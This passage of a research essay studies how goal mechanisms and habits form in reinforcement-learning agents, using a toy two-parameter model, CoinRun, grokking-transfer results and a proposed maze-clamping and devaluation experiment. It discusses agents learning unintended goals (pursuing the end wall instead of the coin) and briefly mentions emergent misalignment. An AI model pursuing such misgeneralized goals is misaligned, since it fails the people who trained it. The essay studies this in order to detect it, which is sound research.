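With h starting at 1, gp reaches one half at t ≈ 26 and eventually replaces the habit entirely, because only gp fits every level. This suggests that for agents trained from scratch, even a few levels where the habit fails could matter a great deal. Koch's team found that moving the coin in a small share of CoinRun levels made the agent miss it less often. But those agents may have learned a better habit, such as heading for anything that looks like a coin, rather than a goal mechanism.

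### What pretraining supplies

Language models already have much of their machinery when fine-tuning begins. If pretraining has supplied an action selector at p = 1 and there is no habit, the product gp reaches half its final value at t ≈ 0.68 if p stays fixed, or at t ≈ 0.59 if p can keep changing. Fine-tuning could then produce a new goal quickly and without a plateau, so a developer waiting for a sudden change in the loss would miss it.

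Pretraining may supply target representations too. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) trained a transformer on records of goal-directed behavior in a grid world, with the subgoals unlabeled. Linear probes on the frozen network could decode the subgoals, with accuracy jumping from 30 to about 50 percent around the middle layers. This suggests that a model trained to predict purposeful behavior may represent many possible targets before reinforcement learning trains it to pursue any of them, though it doesn't show that the network pursued the subgoals.

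Experiments on simpler tasks confirm that a ready-made part can remove a delay. Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Grok for You*, studied grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples long before it learns to handle new ones. They trained a small network until it generalized partially, then used its embedding, the layer that turns each input symbol into a list of numbers, to initialize a larger network. The larger network generalized with almost no delay. In one task, the small network had only three hidden neurons and could not have exceeded 75 percent accuracy, yet its embedding was good enough for the larger network, so a supplied part doesn't have to be finished to help.

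The transferred part does have to be relevant to the new task. When Xu and colleagues used embeddings from a general-purpose OpenAI model for addition modulo 113, the delay remained. Gopalani and Hu found that even embeddings already trained on the same task did not remove the plateau in their transformer, probably because learning where to attend was the slow step. *Beyond Embedding Transfer* (2026) found that copying a network's internal blocks as well as its embeddings made generalization on arithmetic modulo 113 begin about 617 steps sooner. Parts from a network that had learned to add two handwritten digits also helped another network learn a variant in which the first digit counts double.

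The two-number model is too simple here. Its two numbers play identical roles, so neither can be the slow step. To apply it to a language model, researchers would need to know which parts pretraining has supplied and which part is delaying the rest.

Reinforcement learning on copies of a language model saved at different points in pretraining gives a rough indication of what the model could already do. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that early copies of OLMo-2 improved little on arithmetic problems with either correct or random rewards. Later copies improved with correct rewards, and later still, some also improved greatly with random rewards. Random rewards carry no information about the right answers, so that improvement must have come largely from something the model could already do. In this last stage, though, the average effect of random rewards varied widely across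 12 copies, from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8.

These results concern arithmetic, not goals, but they show that the same fine-tuning can have very different effects depending on what the model learned in pretraining. In the extreme case, the target representation and the action selector both exist already, and fine-tuning only has to connect or strengthen them. Emergent misalignment may be an example, since a base model can already contain the persona direction.

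Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, propose a control that would help here. They compare the trained model with a "told copy", which is the model before the extra training, with the training examples in its prompt. If the told copy changes in the same way as the trained model, fine-tuning need not have formed anything new. If it doesn't, but can use such examples on another task, the training did something that reading the examples could not. Even then, the training might have strengthened a character that the model already knew, so they suggest a separate test for personas.

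### What the model with a habit leaves out

In the model, an error always produces a training signal, but a reinforcement-learning agent learns only from what happens to it, which depends partly on its habits. An agent that always runs to the right may never touch a coin on the left, and so never get the reward that could teach it to go there. The habit could therefore be a greater obstacle to learning than the formula suggests.

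The increase from 4.6 to 19 could be smaller with a different optimizer. It assumes plain gradient descent, in which a smaller error means a smaller step. An optimizer that uses only the sign of each slope takes steps of the same size however large the error is, so the habit would not slow g and p down. Adam falls somewhere in between, depending on how noisy the slopes are.

The model also treats the habit and the goal mechanism as separate, although they may share parts. Dodging obstacles is useful both to an agent that runs right by habit and to one that seeks the coin. Singh and colleagues found that half-formed parts of one strategy can help another form, while a finished strategy can block it. Their toy model includes a penalty for keeping both strategies. The one that forms faster takes over first, then fades as the slower but slightly better one develops.

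If a goal and a habit interact like this, a goal could form early in training and a habit could later replace it. This would resemble the behavior of the rats that stopped responding to devaluation after long practice. Testing an agent only at the end of training could then miss a goal it once had. The comparison with animals is loose, however. Schulz and Scheuber cite five failed attempts to produce habits in healthy people through very long training.

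### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have clamped part of an agent's goal mechanism during training, holding it fixed while the rest of the agent learned. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes developmental interpretability as a mixture of mathematical theory and checkpoint analysis, neither of which involves clamping. Bush and colleagues tracked plans across the checkpoints of their Sokoban agent, and *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* examined a finished model. Singh and colleagues did clamp parts of two competing strategies during training, but their network labeled images and had no meaningful goals.

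A good starting point would be a small maze with a cup and a ball in random places, where only the cup earns a reward. The network assigns a value to every square. These values are its target representation, and a planner turns them into moves. Researchers would train copies of the network from the same random weights under four conditions.

| What researchers clamp | What to expect if the parts form jointly |
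|---|---|
| Nothing | A plateau, then both parts form |
| The planner, in working order | The values form quickly, without a plateau |
| The values, with the cup's set high | The planner forms quickly, without a plateau |
| The planner, so that its moves ignore the values | The values don't form |

If the values form even when the planner doesn't use them, something else is training them, perhaps a critic. If they form sooner with a working planner but still show a plateau, the target representation may consist of parts that depend on each other.

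The working planner could be an ordinary route-finding calculation that takes the network's own values as input, as long as it is smooth enough for the training signal to pass through. A planner from another trained network would be riskier, because it might need the values in a different form. Even in the two-number model, g = p = −1 solves the task as well as g = p = 1, so supplying p = 1 hinders training if g has started to grow in the negative direction.

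Clamping too much can also interfere with learning. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* reports that learning slowed severely when every head in the first layer was forced to attend to the previous token, and suggests that some of those heads may have been helping with copying. A planner in a real agent might likewise do other work, such as tracking where the agent has been. The maze experiment avoids this problem by building the planner and the values into separate places, but that means it can't show whether an ordinary network would separate them.

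In reinforcement learning, an agent with a working planner will reach the cup more often and get more rewards to learn from, so its values might form sooner for that reason alone. Researchers could avoid this by recording one set of episodes and training all the copies on it. Schulz and Scheuber describe using a similar control in an earlier experiment, where paired copies of a small language model took the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on what it did. They add that when an experiment measures learning, the copies should share the optimizer's running statistics as well as their weights.

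Devaluation would then test whether the agent has a goal at all. The most important copy to test is the one that trained with nothing clamped. A copy with a supplied planner should pass almost automatically, since the researchers gave it a mechanism that acts on values. The test could work like the coin-and-gem test in CoinRun, with the cup as the devalued object and the ball as the control.

Schulz and Scheuber have proposed, but have not yet run, a devaluation test for machines that would help with the five-room mouse's problem. They want to find out whether compulsive behavior comes from a weak goal system or from excessively strong habits. They would train one copy of an agent briefly and another for a long time, make the outcome worthless, and test both without feedback. They would then silence the pathway that leads directly from a cue to a response. If the agent starts to respond to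 the devaluation, it already had a goal mechanism that a habit was overriding. In the five-room mouse, removing the habit's +0.77 would leave −0.23, and the mouse would turn away from the cheese.

Schulz and Scheuber note that silencing works only if researchers can distinguish the goal-directed components from the habitual ones. That would be very hard in a language model but seems feasible in the maze agent. Clamped networks may also need so few training steps that the whole experiment takes little compute.

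### Which goal forms

If the experiment showed that the values and the planner depend on each other, researchers would know when a goal forms and what sustains it, but not why the agent values one thing rather than another. In the maze, they determined what the agent would value by rewarding the cup and moving the two objects independently. In CoinRun, the coin and the end wall always appeared together, so the reward did not distinguish between them.

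To include this in the model, split the target representation into a number c for the coin and a number w for the wall:

L = ½(1 − (c + w)p)².

At every moment, c and w receive the same signal, p(1 − (c + w)p). The difference between them therefore never changes, and whichever starts larger stays larger. If both start at 0.01, they stay equal. The product still plateaus and then rises suddenly, but that curve depends on the sum of c and w, not on how the sum is divided between them.

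The balance changes if the network detects one object more strongly. Suppose the wall's signal is twice as strong, so that the output is (c + 2w)p. Then w also grows twice as fast as c, and the wall ends up with about four times as much influence on the agent's moves. This imbalance comes from the difference in signal strength, so if researchers supplied the planner from the start and clamped it, the goal would form sooner but the agent would still mostly pursue the wall.

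In a larger network, supplying a part could change the outcome. For instance, a planner that can handle only nearby objects might favor whatever tends to be close to the agent. But to find out whether it does, researchers would have to move the coin away from the wall and see where the agent goes.
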